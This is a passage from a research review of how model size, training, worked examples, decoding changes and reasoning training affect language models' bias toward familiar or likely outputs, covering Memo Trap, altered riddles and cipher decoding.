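A small model can't wrongly complete "Absence makes the heart grow" from memory if it has never learned the saying. Small models memorize less text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found passages that a model with 6 billion parameters could continue word for word but smaller models could not.

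Memorizing more phrases could by itself lower a larger model's accuracy. Suppose that models of every size get 25% of Memo Trap items right when they have memorized the phrase and 85% when they haven't. A small model that has memorized half the phrases would score 55%, and a large one that has memorized 90% of them would score 31%. These are almost exactly PaLM's scores at 1 billion and 62 billion parameters. In this example, the larger model scores lower even though both models are equally likely to complete a memorized phrase instead of following the instruction.

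The experiments on contradicted facts had the same problem. For Memo Trap, researchers could test whether each model knows a phrase by giving it the start without the instruction, then compare accuracy only on phrases that every model completes correctly. If accuracy still fell with size on those phrases, the decline couldn't be explained by smaller models not knowing them. Researchers would also need to record how strongly each model prefers the familiar ending, because a larger model may be more certain of a phrase that a smaller one barely knows.

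For newer models, size may be a poor substitute for checking whether the model has memorized a phrase. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) estimated how many idioms from six languages several models had memorized and concluded that larger models may not always know more of them.

A small model could reach the 85% in the example without following instructions. The Memo Trap prompt contains "heavy" but not "fonder", so a model that tends to repeat recent words will prefer "heavy" even if it doesn't understand the request. The same tendency would help with "prios" and with the 4 in 462. To detect it, researchers could ask for a quote that does not end in "heavy". A model that only repeats words should still choose "heavy".

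PaLM's smallest model seems to have succeeded in different ways on different tasks. It scored 54.6% on Memo Trap, only slightly better than guessing. On Resisting Correction it scored 92.6%, so it could evidently copy unusual words, and ignorance of English explains its success there less fully. It may still have had weaker expectations about spelling and grammar than the larger models.

In some Redefine items, the instruction competes with a calculation instead of a memorized phrase. One example that Wei and colleagues use tells the model to treat 998+109 as text and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1. A small model that can't add avoids this mistake. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organizers' announcement, listed Redefine as a hard task with a misleading easier task inside it, but the organizers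 moved it to the strong-prior group in the later paper.

Redefine is also the least direct test of output probability. "Heavy" is an unlikely end to the saying and "prios" is an unlikely word, but the digit 4 is unlikely only as an answer to a question about π. Redefine is therefore better evidence about conflicts between a prompt and stored knowledge than about the likelihood of the answer itself.

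### The missing matched items

Measuring the accuracy gap would require a second set of items for each task, in which the familiar option is correct. For Memo Trap, the instruction could specify a quote that ends in "fonder", with the rest of the prompt and the two options unchanged. For Resisting Correction, the sentence to repeat could contain "priors". The contest didn't include these items, so any claim that the gap widened is an inference.

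Accuracy very likely fell in cases where the instruction and the prior favor different words, because the larger model should do at least as well as the smaller one when both favor the same word.

PaLM's results on Resisting Correction strengthen the argument. Its smallest model got 92.6% of the unlikely words right, so even with a perfect score on ordinary sentences, its gap would be only 7.4 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model got 72.8% of the unlikely words right, so its gap was wider as long as it scored above 80.2% on ordinary sentences. It very likely did, since it only had to repeat an ordinary word after seeing two examples of copying. But the smallest model also trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of parameters alone.

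It is harder to say how much the gap widened. The table shows two possibilities for PaLM's smallest model on Memo Trap. In the first, the model ignores the instruction and picks the same ending whichever word the prompt asks for. In the second, it picks the familiar ending whenever it has memorized the phrase and otherwise follows the instruction. The table is based on the assumption that the 62-billion-parameter model always gets the familiar endings right.

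| PaLM model | Changed ending correct (measured) | Familiar ending correct (assumed) | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ignores the instruction | 54.6% | 45.4% | −9 points | 50.0% |
| 1 billion, follows it on unknown phrases | 54.6% | 100% | 45 points | 77.3% |
| 62 billion | 31.0% | 100% | 69 points | 65.5% |

The gap widens in both cases, by 78 points or by 24, but the averages support opposite conclusions about following instructions. If the small model wasn't following instructions, the larger one is better overall, despite its lower score on Memo Trap. If the small model was following them whenever it hadn't memorized the phrase, the larger one is worse overall. The published scores fit both cases, so a falling score on Memo Trap isn't enough to show that larger models are worse at following instructions.

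A gap can also widen without any decline in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues describe earlier tests of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, in which the prompt contained either clean code or code with subtle bugs. Larger models wrote more correct code after both kinds of prompt, but the difference in accuracy between the two grew with model size. A contest that accepted only falling scores would have excluded this result. Buggy code in the prompt makes further bugs a more likely continuation, so the result resembles the gap between likely and unlikely correct answers, although the researchers varied the input rather than the answer.

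Some related tasks would be easy to turn into matched comparisons. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) swaps the names of two built-in Python functions, such as "len" and "print", then compares the probability of code that respects the swap with that of the usual code. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy on this task got worse with scale. The matching test would compare the same two options without the swap, so that the usual code is correct.

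Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, come closer to a matched design. They gave new values to 15 constants, including π and the speed of light, and to common units of measurement. They then asked models free-response and multiple-choice questions using both the original and the new values. Larger models were more likely to answer with the memorized value. Changing the prompt affected how often this happened but didn't eliminate it.

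However, some of the harder questions are less clear than the one about the first digit of π. One asks for the surface area of the Earth after the prompt redefines π as, say, 500. A model that gives the real area may be relying on memory, but its answer is also reasonable, because changing the value of a symbol doesn't change the size of the planet. Questions that can only be about the new value, such as π multiplied by 3, provide better evidence that the prior has overridden the instruction.

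## Whether the decline reverses with more scale, training or examples

The contest results on memorized phrases don't show what happens in larger models. In U-shaped scaling, accuracy falls as models grow, then rises again at larger sizes. Wei and colleagues looked for this pattern by running the eleven prize tasks on the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which had about twice as many parameters as any model in the contest and nearly five times the training compute. With this model included, accuracy followed a U shape on six tasks, still fell with size on four, and rose with size on one.

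Memo Trap and Resisting Correction were among the six, while accuracy on Redefine kept declining. The table shows PaLM's accuracy in percent, first with the contest's prompt and then with one extra worked example.

| PaLM parameters | Memo Trap | With example | Resisting Correction | With example | Redefine | With example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6 | 55.9 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
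| 8 billion | 33.5 | 38.3 | 72.8 | 90.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| 62 billion | 31.0 | 44.1 | 76.7 | 96.6 | 56.7 | 67.1 |
| 540 billion | 40.2 | 57.8 | 82.7 | 98.4 | 44.1 | 69.1 |

With the contest's prompt, the largest model regained only 9 of the 24 points lost on Memo Trap and half of the 20 lost on Resisting Correction. It still did worse than random guessing on Memo Trap. On Redefine, the biggest drop came with the last increase in model size.

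The left side of each U is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because the 1-billion-parameter model trained on far less text than the other three. Without that model, accuracy on Resisting Correction rises with size. Accuracy on Memo Trap falls by only 2.5 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, which could be chance, and then rises. Of the three tasks, only Redefine shows a clear decline among PaLM models trained on the same text. For the other two, the evidence of a decline comes mainly from other model families.

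The right side of the Memo Trap curve depends on a single model. The 9-point rise is too large to be sampling error on 936 items, but GPT-4's low score on this task suggests that the rise may not occur in other model families.

### What one example changes

For the columns labeled "with example", Wei and colleagues put one randomly chosen solved item from the same task before each question. On all four tasks where scores had still been falling as models grew, the trend became U-shaped or flat. It was flat on Redefine, where scores stayed between 65% and 69% at every size.

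Larger models benefited more from the example. On Memo Trap, it added 0.05 log-odds units for the smallest model, then 0.21, 0.56 and 0.71 as size increased. The benefit also grew with each increase in size on the other two tasks, and on Redefine the example made the smallest model worse. Larger models may assign a higher probability to the usual ending of a phrase, but they evidently also respond more to an example showing that this ending is wrong.

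However, the models may not have learned to follow the instruction. In every Memo Trap item, the unusual ending is correct, so a model could learn from the example to pick whichever option fits the saying less well. It would then correctly choose "heavy" to complete "Absence makes the heart grow", but it might also avoid "fonder" when the prompt asked for that word.

The choice of example also mattered. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues used one handwritten example for all the questions in a task. On Memo Trap, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% with this example, compared with 44.1% with randomly chosen ones. This 25.6-point gap is larger than the gap between any two PaLM sizes with the contest's own prompt. But even with a fixed example, accuracy on Pattern Matching Suppression, in which the model must break a repeating pattern, stayed below 3% at every size.

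Adding written reasoning to the handwritten example raised Memo Trap accuracy further, to 90.4% at 62 billion parameters and 82.5% at 540 billion. The models had to write out their answers in this test, and the smallest one got only 4.5% right. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to reason in steps. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how strongly it preferred the familiar endings.

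### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shape arises because each task contains a true task and a distractor task. In Memo Trap, the true task is to end the quotation as instructed, and the distractor task is to repeat the famous version. Small models can do neither and score around 50%. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they answer wrongly. The largest models can do both, and they ignore the distractor.

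This fits PaLM's results on Memo Trap fairly well, since the smallest model scored 54.6%. It doesn't fit Resisting Correction, where the smallest model got 92.6% right and must have been able to do the true task, or Redefine, where the smallest model did much better than chance and the largest one hadn't recovered. The contest's organizers put all three tasks in their strong-prior group, separate from the tasks they attributed to distractors.

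The two explanations are closer than those labels suggest. In the log-odds account of Memo Trap, the model's preference for the instructed ending is the sum of its prior, which favors the familiar ending, and the effect of the instruction. Suppose the prior gets stronger as the model memorizes the phrase, then levels off, while the effect of the instruction keeps growing. With invented numbers, the sums for a small, medium and large model might be −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, −8 + 6 = −2, and −9 + 11 = 2. The curve is U-shaped even though the largest model has the strongest prior.

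Measuring each model's preference without the instruction would show whether the prior had leveled off. Wei and colleagues warn that testing a distractor task by itself is imperfect because the two tasks may affect each other. They also call their explanation speculative.

### Size and training text in Pythia

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so they isolate the effect of size better than commercial models, whose training can change between versions. Researchers can compare different sizes after the same amount of training, or follow one size as it trains on more text.

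Michaelov and Bergen did both, using eight sizes and saving points from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. This gave them 64 accuracy scores per task, to which they fitted a linear regression:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × log(tokens) + b₃ × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

Because all the variables were first put on a common scale with a mean of zero, the coefficient b₁ describes the effect of size at an average amount of training, and b₂ describes the effect of training at an average size. The interaction, b₃, shows whether more training affects large models differently from small ones.

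For each coefficient, they report a t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A negative t-value means accuracy fell. A value far from zero means the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily that it is large. They also correct the p-values for testing twelve tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Training tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
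| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 |

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell with both model size and training, and training lowered it more in larger models (p < 0.001 for all three effects). We would expect this if the decline came from memorizing sayings, because a model has more chances to memorize them as it trains on more text.

On Resisting Correction, both size and training helped, and the interaction between them wasn't significant (p = 0.10). But the largest model, which had been among the best at this task, got worse late in training. A regression that fits one overall trend can easily miss a decline confined to a single model. The contest organizers also tested a series of Anthropic models, and only the 52-billion-parameter version began to decline on this task during training. Both results fit the idea that accuracy on this task falls only once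 the preference for correct English is strong enough.

The t-values probably overstate the certainty, because the regression treats the eight scores for each size as independent even though they come from a single training run. Michaelov and Bergen also note that one model of a given size may have quirks that another wouldn't. Still, this is the best evidence that size itself can lower accuracy on Memo Trap. It doesn't contradict the recovery in PaLM, because the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and PaLM improved only somewhere between 62 and 540 billion.

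### Impossible events with familiar words

More recent work with Pythia measures the prior directly, with no competing instruction. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to possible and impossible sentences. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A guest is unlikely to discover a cure, but a medication or a stamp can't. A model counted as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability.

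The hardest comparison was between "guest" and "medication". "Medication" makes the sentence impossible, but it is closely related to "cure" and "disease". On 154 English pairs of this kind, no model in the main experiments, including recent versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, scored above 43%. On a smaller set of Mandarin sentences, no model scored above 50%.

Relatedness is usually a good cue, since a text about disease is more likely to mention medication than guests. A model that has learned this will raise the probability of "medication" even where the grammar requires somebody who can make a discovery. In a separate analysis, Michaelov and colleagues found that relatedness affected the results even after they accounted for how common the words were and how plausible people found the sentences. They also added a period to each sentence so that "medication" couldn't be the start of a longer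 phrase such as "medication company".

In the fully trained Pythia models, scale improved most comparisons but not the hardest one:

| Sentence the model should prefer | 14 million parameters | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" over "medication" | 60.6% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| "guest" over "stamp" | 56.1% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| "guest" over "medication" | 29.7% | 28.4% | 29.0% |

The last two rows use the same possible sentences, so the difference between them shows how much a related impossible word lowers accuracy. The difference grew from 26 percentage points in the smallest model to 46 at 410 million parameters, then stayed at around 45 for most of the larger ones. In log-odds, it rose from 1.1 in the smallest model to 1.9 in the largest. Scale therefore didn't reduce the effect of relatedness, and among the smaller models the effect grew with scale.

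Earlier evidence suggested that larger models depend less on how common individual words are. These results show that a weaker preference for common words doesn't mean a weaker prior in general. But the models were only predicting text, with no instruction to choose the possible event. A model with the same expectations might still follow an instruction to write "guest".

### Larger models and flipped labels

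The best evidence against a general decline is a test in which larger models were better at overriding what they had learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with switched labels. A prompt might show 16 favorable film reviews labeled "negative" and 16 unfavorable ones labeled "positive", then ask for the label of a new review. A model that learns from the examples should label a favorable review "negative" and an unfavorable one "positive".

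The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a score well below 50% means the model followed the switched examples. Across six tasks, small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with switched ones. The lowest score among the PaLM models was 31%. The GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter one, fell only to about 50%, which means they stopped relying on the ordinary meanings but didn't adopt the new ones.

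Unlike Memo Trap, this experiment has a matched condition. When ordinary examples made the familiar label correct, text-davinci-002 gave it 90.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the unfamiliar label when switched examples made that one correct, a gap of about 13 points. A small model that ignored the examples and labeled 75% of reviews in the ordinary way would score 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. So on this task, the gap narrowed as models became more capable. The PaLM results make it more likely that size was a cause, because the three PaLM versions in this study differed only in size.

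"Negative" is a common word that is unlikely only as a label for a favorable review, so this test is closer to Redefine than to decoding "owl".

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed which label to use. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's two smaller versions performed at about chance, while the largest did much better. Larger models were therefore better at learning from the examples, as well as at overriding familiar answers.

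Scale helps with flipped labels but hurts on Memo Trap, possibly because the two prompts contain different amounts of evidence. Memo Trap gives a single instruction, while the flipped-label test gives 32 consistent examples. If scale strengthens both the prior and the response to each example, a large model could fail with one instruction and succeed with 32 examples. PaLM's results on Memo Trap fit this explanation, because even one example helped the larger models more.

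The small models also fail for different reasons. A small model may already have learned that "wonderful" suggests a positive review, so it has to override that association. On Memo Trap, it may not have memorized the saying.

The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Instruction-tuned PaLM models were better than the ordinary versions at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo", but worse at following flipped labels, though none scored clearly below chance. But FLAN-T5, which is also instruction-tuned, did very well on Memo Trap. The difference may be that Memo Trap prompts contain an explicit instruction, while the flipped-label prompt includes no notice that the labels have changed. A model trained to be helpful could reasonably treat the examples as mistakes.

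*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) shows that further training can restore the lost ability to follow switched labels. Symbol tuning trains a model on examples that use arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels, so the model has to learn what the symbols mean from the prompt. At every size tested, symbol-tuned models were much better at following switched labels than instruction-tuned models, even though symbol tuning included no switched labels. On some datasets, they followed the switched labels much more often than chance. A newer model's smaller gap could therefore come from this sort of training.

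Small models of 2025 still had trouble with the task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they gave the switched label for 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about what they would have scored by guessing.

### Strengthening the prompt during decoding

Researchers can also change the balance between the prior and the prompt without training the model again. The method that Shi and colleagues tested on Memo Trap is called context-aware decoding. Its general formula combines the scores, called logits, that each possible next token gets with and without the context:

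adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves normally. The adjusted score contains the prior once and the effect of the context 1 + α times, so any α above one third would change the medium-sized model's answer in the invented example above.

Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for Memo Trap and for two tests based on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. In the ordinary version, the model answers a question using a document that contains the right answer. In NQ-Swap, a random name replaces the answer in the document, and the model should give the new name. The difference between the two scores is similar to an accuracy gap, since the document agrees with the world in one test and often contradicts what the model has memorized in the other. These are the differences in percentage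 points:

| Family and sizes | Smaller model, normal | Larger model, normal | Smaller model, adjusted | Larger model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 and 30 billion | 10.4 | 14.7 | −4.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 and 20 billion | 12.8 | 6.7 | −1.3 | −4.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 and 30 billion | 10.6 | 14.2 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 and 11 billion | 10.4 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

With normal decoding, the larger model had a wider gap in three of the four families, by 2 to 4 points. The gap in those three families also widened when measured in log-odds. The changes are modest, and the questions aren't perfectly matched, because NQ-Swap includes only questions whose answers are names or similar items.

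The adjustment reduced the gap in all eight models and reversed it in five. Much of the gap therefore depended on how strongly the models weighted the document. Larger models did not always gain more from the adjustment. On NQ-Swap, it added 18 points for the smaller OPT model and 14 for the larger one, but 25 and 28 for the two LLaMA models. Across the full range of OPT sizes, though, the benefit generally grew with size on both NQ-Swap and Memo Trap.

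For a cipher, the method would have a serious drawback, because it might close the gap partly by lowering accuracy on ordinary sentences. In the example with "come" and "code", doubling the effect of the coded letters would let the small model choose "code" when it read the third letter correctly. But it would also double the effect of a misread letter, so the model could no longer use its knowledge of English to correct the mistake.

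### Altered phrases, puzzles and riddles in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Gema and colleagues reran the three memorized-phrase tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 to see how accuracy changes when a model reasons for longer. They plotted the scores but didn't give exact figures. All three models improved on Resisting Correction as they reasoned more. On Memo Trap, o4-mini and o3 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once extended reasoning was switched on.

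*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) tests 13 models on multiple-choice questions about proverbs. One version leaves the true ending out of the options, and another includes it. The benchmark also adds a control that Memo Trap needed by asking each model to complete the same proverbs from memory. This separates a model that can complete a proverb but chooses the wrong answer from one that never learned it. As the title indicates, completing the proverbs was easier than choosing an answer.

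Models have similar trouble with altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues changed 25 well-known logic puzzles in 149 ways, so that the usual solution no longer worked. The strongest of the 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the original solution. Size wasn't the only influence, since Qwen 2.5 got 74 answers right and Mistral got 33, though both have 7 billion parameters.

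In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 30 pairs of riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models answered each question ten times with extended reasoning off. On average they got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions.

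The altered riddles weren't harder in themselves. People got 80.5% of them right, compared with 50.5% of the originals. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Gap | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 20 points | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 69 points | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 47 points | 2.8 |
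| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 48 points | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 49 points | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 7 points | 1.5 |

Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models and Haiku its smaller one, so their scores resemble the decline on Memo Trap. But Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, and they come from different releases. OpenAI's newer model had about the same gap as its older one, while Google's newer model had nearly closed the gap. The individual scores are also imprecise because there were only 30 pairs. The 95% interval for Opus on altered riddles runs from about 20% to 43%.

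Fascendini and colleagues measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Opus looked for a trick in an estimated 78% of its answers to altered riddles, and Gemini in only 3%.

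Gemini's result shows that a model can memorize a riddle and still detect a change in the question, but it doesn't show that scale is the reason. People have been posting altered puzzles online for years to show models failing, so newer models may have trained on many of them. Testing newly altered versions of less famous riddles would help rule this out.

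## Models trained to reason before answering

Training a language model to reason before it answers can improve it without making it larger. OpenAI released an early model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Reasoning training has a different objective from next-token prediction, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever text comes next. In reasoning training, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the chains that led to correct answers. A correct answer can earn the same reward whether it is an ordinary sentence or gibberish, so this stage doesn't directly favor likely text. But the model has already been trained on next-token prediction, and reasoning training doesn't undo that. It could even strengthen the model's bias toward likely text. If most training problems have sensible answers,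 a model will usually earn more reward by checking that its answer sounds sensible.

A reasoning-trained model also uses more computation on each answer because it writes more tokens, whereas a larger model uses more computation per token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model of that name learned to write longer chains of reasoning on hard problems, in which it checked its steps, corrected them or tried another approach.

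Checking each decoded letter could help a lot with a cipher. In the example with "come" and "code", the small model's likelihood ratio of 475 was too low to outweigh its prior. If the model decoded the letter again and got the same result, and errors in the two attempts were independent, the ratio would rise to about 226,000 and it would answer "code". A real model would gain less, because whatever caused it to misread the letter once may cause it to do so again.

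### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview on decoding ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing sentences. Because each answer was fairly expensive, they left out the tasks with large datasets. The model did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones in all four tasks, but they give exact accuracies only for the cipher:

| | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
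| Accuracy on the likeliest sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Accuracy on the least likely sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Gap | 38 points | 45 points |
| Log-odds difference | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Ratio of accuracies (likely ÷ unlikely) | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of errors (unlikely ÷ likely) | 1.8 | 6.6 |

o1-preview decoded scrambled sentences almost as well as GPT-4 decoded ordinary ones. But its accuracy rose even more on ordinary sentences, so the gap grew by 7 points. With 100 sentences in each set, the 95% interval for this change runs from a 9-point reduction to a 23-point increase. The log-odds difference grew by 0.62, with an interval from −0.46 to 1.70. Neither result shows that the gap changed.

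The two ratios changed by more than sampling error would explain, but in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of three equally sensitive models. A model as sensitive as GPT-4 that decoded 92% of ordinary sentences would decode about 62% of scrambled ones. o1-preview decoded 47%, so it showed no sign of being less sensitive than GPT-4.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4 had to answer at once, while o1-preview wrote a chain of thought first. GPT-4 also improved when it wrote out its steps, so some of o1-preview's advantage may come from writing out steps. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so a difference in size may have contributed too.

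Article swapping improved the most. GPT-4's accuracy on this task was 81 points lower for scrambled sentences than for ordinary ones. Any model that gets more than 19% of the scrambled sentences right must have a smaller gap, even if it gets every ordinary sentence right. o1-preview performed so well on the task that it very probably passed 19%. The improvement may be largest here because a model can compare its answer with the input and catch GPT-4's usual mistake, which was to rewrite the sentence instead of copying it. To check a decoded message, by contrast, a model has to decode the message again.

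The size of the gap also depended on the cipher. o1-preview decoded ordinary sentences about equally well in rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12, but it did worse in rot-12 on medium- and low-probability sentences, so the accuracy gap was wider in rot-12. The Bayesian account predicts a wider gap for a cipher that the model decodes less reliably.

### Hidden tokens as a measure of difficulty

OpenAI didn't show users o1-preview's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. In all four tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

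Token counts are most useful when accuracy has reached its ceiling. For example, o1-preview scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. But o1-preview used far more tokens on the second-letter version. A future model might decode every sentence in the cipher test correctly and still use more tokens on the scrambled ones.

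Other research generally supports this use of tokens. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, compared nine OpenAI reasoning settings and found that token use was generally higher on problems where fewer attempts succeeded. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking in each task, average token use grew roughly exponentially with a task's estimated difficulty.

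Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, made narrower comparisons with two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They varied one feature of an arithmetic problem at a time, such as the number of digits or whether the sum required carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version. The paper responds to critics who had noticed that models also write long chains of reasoning for problems as easy as 2 + 2, and suspected that length reflects a learned habit of wordiness. A general habit wouldn't explain why small changes in difficulty affect the length.

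Token counts are much less useful for comparing different models. *OckBench* reports that a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the problems right, while the 397-billion-parameter version averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. If a larger model used fewer extra tokens on unlikely answers, that could be because it writes less in general. Researchers should at least compare the percentage increase in tokens within each model.

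A model can also use extra tokens to recheck an answer that was already correct. It might decode "owl" without difficulty, then decode it three more times because the word is unlikely in that sentence. That would still be an effect of output probability, but the extra tokens would reflect the model's response to unlikely text rather than its ability to decode the cipher.

### Where the bias could enter

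McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for o1-preview's remaining gap. First, the model may favor likely text while writing its chain of thought, just as other models do when they write an answer. This is plausible because, in the experiments with letter-by-letter decoding, GPT-4 often changed its decoded letters when it joined them into a word. Second, a reasoning-trained model may consider several chains and choose the one with the most plausible answer, so it could reach the correct sentence and then reject it because it sounds strange.

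o1-preview's hidden reasoning makes it hard to tell which happened, but other models offer some clues. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested shift ciphers whose answers were either English or nonsense words. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning-trained model, decoded none of the nonsense texts at the shifts they report. It often questioned its answer because the words weren't English, and ran out of tokens before settling on one.

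DeepSeek-R1 produced similar doubts about a nonsense message, writing that the output didn't make sense in English, but it eventually gave the correct answer. This was only one query, because the company's servers were too unstable for a full test. Still, both cases seem to fit the second explanation. The doubts were fairly reasonable, since the prompt included no warning that the message might be nonsense. Adding one would show how much of the problem comes from the model's assumptions about what the user wants.

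DeepSeek-R1 made a different kind of mistake when it had to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. It never gave the correct answer, "udnler coptzh", in five attempts, although Musawi and Lu say that it could produce correct intermediate steps. Two of its answers ended in "copthz", which contains the common English pair "th", but two others replaced "udnler" with "udnelr", which looks no more like English. The model evidently still had trouble copying strange text into its final answer, and a preference for likely text explains only some of the errors.

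Researchers could measure both biases in open models by sampling many reasoning chains for each message. If the model is biased in writing the steps, it would make more decoding or copying errors when the answer is unlikely. If it is biased in choosing between chains, it would reach a correct decoding and then abandon it more often for strange sentences than for ordinary ones.

### Running a program

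McCoy and colleagues again suggest running code to avoid the problem. Musawi and Lu tested this idea with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. When it wrote out the letters to decode messages, it correctly decoded 68% to 100% of the English texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but only 28% to 40% of the nonsense ones.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and give the answer itself, without running the function. This didn't improve its answers, and it still did better on English text. But when the researchers ran its code, every program gave the correct output, whatever the shift and whether or not the text was English. GPT-4o could write the exact rule as a program but couldn't reliably apply it token by token. So having the model write a program closes the gap only if something other than the model runs it.

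McCoy and colleagues argued in their journal article that good performance on their tasks seemed to require code execution, and they took this as support for their account. That claim looks too strong for ordinary sentences, on which o1-preview scored 92%. But it scored 47% on scrambled sentences, which suggests that they were right about unusual text, at least for models of that period.

A test of how training or size affects the model itself needs such tools switched off, because they could hide the gap without changing the model's own predictions.

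### Tests on later models

The closest later evidence is from *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine ciphers. Its results include two pairs of models in which only one model was trained to reason. DeepSeek trained V3 and the reasoning model R1 from the same base model, so they are the same size. Google's pair is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning-trained version, Flash Thinking. Every model was prompted to think step by step, so each pair compares a model that was only prompted to reason with one that was also trained to.

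In one test, Li and colleagues took the 40 texts that a small Llama model found most predictable and added noise, for example by turning "Card Number" into "Card Numbr" and inserting extra symbols. In another, they compared invented private records with familiar literary text, such as quotations from Shakespeare. These are the percentages of rot-13 messages that each model decoded correctly:

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Gap | Literary | Private records | Gap |
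|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 76.1 | 24.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 87.0 | 47.8 | 39.1 |
| Flash Thinking | 62.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 87.0 | 39.1 | 47.8 |

In the noise test, reasoning training was associated with a wider gap for DeepSeek and a narrower one for Gemini. In the second test, the pattern was reversed. None of the four differences is clearly larger than sampling error, since most scores in the second test change in steps of one text in 23. But the reasoning-trained models clearly still did much worse on the less likely text.

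The pairs of texts differ in more than probability. Noise makes a message longer and adds punctuation, private records contain names and numbers, and a model may have memorized a quotation. The models also had to work out the cipher from three examples. When Li and colleagues described the cipher in the prompt, R1's score on the full set of rot-13 messages rose from 73% to 88%, so some of its failures came from not identifying the cipher.

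Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason before answering, had the highest rot-13 score of the seven models in these two tests on all four kinds of text. It decoded 92.5% of the clean messages and 50.5% of the noisy ones.

No published study appears to have repeated McCoy and colleagues' matched design on a reasoning-trained model later than o1-preview, from 2024, or to have varied output probability across several model sizes and reasoning budgets. Current models are far stronger. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Such a model may decode all of the original rot-13 sentences, including the scrambled ones, which would leave no accuracy gap to measure.

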